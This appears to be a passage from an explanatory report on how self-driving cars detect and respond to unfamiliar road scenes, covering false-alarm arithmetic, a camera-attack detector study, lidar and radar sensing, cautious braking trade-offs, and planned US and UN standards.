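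Rarity causes more trouble than the choice of score. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector of unfamiliar scenes catches 95% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary scenes. In 10,000 scenes, it will raise 0.95 genuine alarms on average and about 500 false ones. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

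or about one in 530. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.01%, with no loss of detection.

Requiring two alarms would help a great deal if their errors were independent. Two such detectors would both flag 90% of unfamiliar scenes and 0.25% of ordinary ones, and about one joint alarm in 29 would be genuine. But similar networks tend to make the same mistakes, and errors tend to repeat across consecutive frames, so a second alarm is more useful if it is based on a different kind of evidence.

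### Comparing cameras and frames

One such kind of evidence is whether the car's cameras agree with one another and with what they recorded a moment earlier. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses this evidence to find deliberate interference with the cameras. Three cameras with overlapping views each supply two consecutive pictures, and a small network reduces each picture to 64 numbers. One transformer block compares the cameras, and another compares the two moments. The last layer classifies the current pictures as clean or as showing one of three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabilizer, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, or faint digital patterns that make object detectors report objects that aren't there.

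In a driving simulator, AD2 classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. An existing attack detector with about 20 times as many parameters classified 98.1% correctly. AD2 takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor, so it would add almost no delay.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because AD2 had trained on the same three attacks and all the test samples came from one simulated route. The number of samples of each kind is consistent with 445 moments of driving, each used in ten combinations of clean and attacked pictures. Even if those moments were independent, 445 without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below 0.67%. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, a rate just under that would still mean a false alarm every seven or eight seconds.

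Sahu and colleagues also tested two outlier detectors, which learn what normal pictures look like, so they are closer to what an unfamiliar scene requires. Both caught every blurred picture, but they also classified more than 99% of the clean pictures as attacks. A badly chosen threshold may explain part of this, although a plot of the learned features also showed clean pictures mixed in with two of the three attacks. In this experiment, recognizing a known fault was much easier than recognizing that something was abnormal.

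When a lorry has overturned, nothing is wrong with the pictures, unlike when a lens is blurred. Every camera sees the lorry, and it stays in place between frames. The labels might still disagree, for instance if one camera sees wheels and another only the roof, but two cameras a metre apart see practically the same side of a lorry 150 metres away, because their viewing directions differ by less than half a degree.

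Contradictions between the label and the rest of the evidence could reveal more. *That Person Moves Like a Car* (2023), cited by Sahu and colleagues, uses consistency in space and time to find wrong labels. The same idea could apply to position. A building does not normally stand in a traffic lane, and if another car from the fleet drove through that spot ten minutes earlier, the label "building" is almost certainly wrong, however confident the network is. This check needs no examples of overturned lorries, but it needs an accurate map or a recent recording.

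### Sensing an obstacle without naming it

For braking, it may be enough to know that something solid is in the lane. Lidar measures this directly by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Light takes one microsecond to reach the lorry 150 metres away and return, whether the lorry is upright or on its side. If neighbouring beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they land 26 centimetres apart at that distance, so a lorry surface 10 metres wide and 2.5 metres tall produces over 300 reflections. A piece of tyre 20 centimetres tall could lie between two rows of beams and produce none until the car is closer.

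Radar also measures distance, plus speed along the line of sight, and it works better than lidar in fog. But it usually locates objects less precisely, so a stationary lorry can be hard to distinguish from a bridge or an overhead sign. Driver-assistance systems that ignore many radar reflections from stationary objects avoid braking for bridges, but they may also ignore the lorry.

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes, for example half a metre wide, and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. Developers can take the correct answers for training from lidar recordings, so nobody has to name the objects. A strange load on a trailer is therefore as valid an example of occupied space as a family car. However, a network that works from camera images still depends on its training sample, and it may mistake the lorry's pale roof for sky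 and report empty space.

A car fitted with lidar may still fail to use it. Sahu and colleagues attacked two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, that combine camera pictures with lidar. The attacks changed only the pictures. The programs were graded by a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic offence. Transfuser scored a perfect 100 without an attack, but only 0.13 when every camera frame was blurred. It still covered 65% of the route, but the penalties were about as severe as those for 12 collisions with other vehicles. Transfuser was trained on clear pictures and apparently did not learn to rely on lidar when the pictures became useless. It would be safer to give the lidar a separate route to the brakes, so that a mistaken label cannot keep the car from braking for a solid obstacle.

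The car also loses a lot of information when it cannot identify an object. Suppose something a metre tall stands beside the lane 40 metres ahead, and the car is travelling at 20 metres a second. A cardboard box will probably still be there in two seconds, but a child running at three metres a second could be six metres away, in front of the car. The software must either allow for a child every time, and so slow down for many boxes, or assume that unknown objects stay still, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

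Distance measurements also cannot show whether the car can safely drive over or through an object. A lidar can detect a plastic bag, a cloud of steam and a concrete block, but only the block justifies an emergency stop. Distance measurements also cannot show that a lane is closed or what a police officer's signal means. Label-free sensing is therefore much more useful for the overturned lorry than for most of the construction zones in Waymo's recalls.

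### Responding to doubt

With only one alarm in 530 genuine, a car that brakes hard for each alarm would be intolerable. But an alarm can justify a mild response even if it is probably false. If a response costs C when the alarm is false and avoids harm H when it is genuine, it is worthwhile on average when

p · H > (1 − p) · C

where p is the probability that the alarm is genuine. With the numbers above, H has to be at least 526 times C. Easing off the accelerator for two seconds could easily meet this condition if the alternative is hitting a lorry at 108 km/h. Braking so hard that the car behind might hit it may not.

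Slowing gently while recognition is uncertain can substantially increase a car's margin for stopping. Suppose the car is 150 metres from the lorry and recognition remains uncertain for two seconds. If the car keeps its speed of 30 metres per second, it is then 90 metres away and needs 64 metres to stop with hard braking, which leaves 26 metres to spare. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during those two seconds, it is 94 metres away, travelling at 26 metres per second, and needs 48 metres to stop, which leaves 46 metres. If the alarm was false, slowing down delays the passengers by about a second.

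Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes the harm that harsher responses can cause. It summarizes a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation, based on workplace-safety records, which found that Waymo and Zoox test cars had caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in the previous year, including sprains and whiplash. Sudden braking was the most common cause, and the cars often braked for debris that did not exist. The records are incomplete, and an injury rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven. Engadget also reports that a malfunction in Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the middle of the road. The malfunction shows what could happen if one false alarm affected a whole fleet, although it was not a response to an unfamiliar scene.

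A needless stop can also delay an ambulance. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to keep driverless vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances.

Simulator tests by Sahu and colleagues include a small example of excessive caution. Without any attack, Interfuser, which has a controller that applies safety limits to its driving, committed no offences but completed only 74% of its 1,130-metre route before time ran out, because it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily. Transfuser, which has no such controller, finished the same route without an offence. The caution helped under some attacks. When blur affected every eleventh frame, Interfuser scored 70 and Transfuser 36. These scores vary a lot and appear to come from single runs, since Interfuser sometimes scored higher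 under attack than without it. They therefore illustrate the trade-off but are weak evidence of its size.

When slowing is not enough, the usual fallback is to stop. A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle. Despite the name, the risk depends on where the car stops. Stopping at the kerb of a quiet street carries little risk, but stopping in the middle lane of a freeway makes the car an unexpected obstacle for the traffic behind it. China's new mandatory standard partly addresses this. For systems that normally hand control back to a person, if the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre and be capable of changing lanes to do so, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The standard applies to new vehicle types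 from 1 July 2027.

A car can also ask a remote employee to interpret the scene. This works if the car has already stopped. In the lorry example, the employee would have less than five seconds to receive the picture, understand it and reply, so the car has to slow down before asking.

False alarms limit this remedy too. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet one new scene a minute and use the detector from the base-rate example to decide when to call for help. The remote staff would receive about 3,000 false calls an hour and fewer than six genuine ones. If each call took two minutes, about 100 people would have to be on duty at all times, and after checking hundreds of empty roads they might well overlook the lorry. A fleet could reduce calls by having cars call only when slowing down has not resolved the doubt.

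### What the planned US standards would require

No US federal standard yet sets out how an automated car must drive, in ordinary scenes or unfamiliar ones. NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The document doesn't propose specific requirements, but it explains that by law any such standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. The test procedures must also be objective, and manufacturers must be able to use them to make sure that a vehicle complies.

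Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's current term ends in January 2029. The schedule looks tight. NHTSA planned to request public comments in October 2026, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, mentions no such request among the agency's recent actions. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry consortium to gather data for the standard. It was announced in July 2026, so it would run past the end of the term.

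It is hard to test objectively how a car handles an unfamiliar scene. If NHTSA publishes a test in which a lorry lies across a lane, every manufacturer will train on overturned lorries. That would be an improvement, but the test would no longer measure how a car handles something new. NHTSA could instead keep a large set of scenes, choose some at random after a manufacturer has submitted its software, and apply a fixed criterion such as stopping without hitting anything. But Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, told Stillman that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements, and no manufacturer could be certain of passing a test it had not seen.

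An opinion piece in Streetsblog suggests testing what a self-driving car does when its confidence drops. Manufacturers would have to identify situations in which ordinary driving rules may not apply and demonstrate the car's low-confidence response in each. Regulators would also limit what remote staff may authorize and require a record of their actions. Such tests can be objective, because an examiner can see whether a car slows down. They would not show how reliably the car's confidence drops when it should, and a car that labels what is ahead as a building with high confidence would never start the procedure.

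The United Nations' draft global regulation relies less on fixed tests. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the draft's requirements for manufacturers, including a safety management system, a safety case (an organized argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after vehicles go on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A regulator could use the safety case to ask how a manufacturer estimated its rate of missed unfamiliar scenes, and use the monitoring data to check the answer, though the quality of the result would depend on how rigorously the regulator questioned the manufacturer.

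The United States voted for the UN regulation on 24 June 2026, according to NHTSA, but the vote did not make it US law. The Federal Register notice says that each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but may decide that it cannot. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its own proposed programme for evaluating automated vehicles, two days after the vote.
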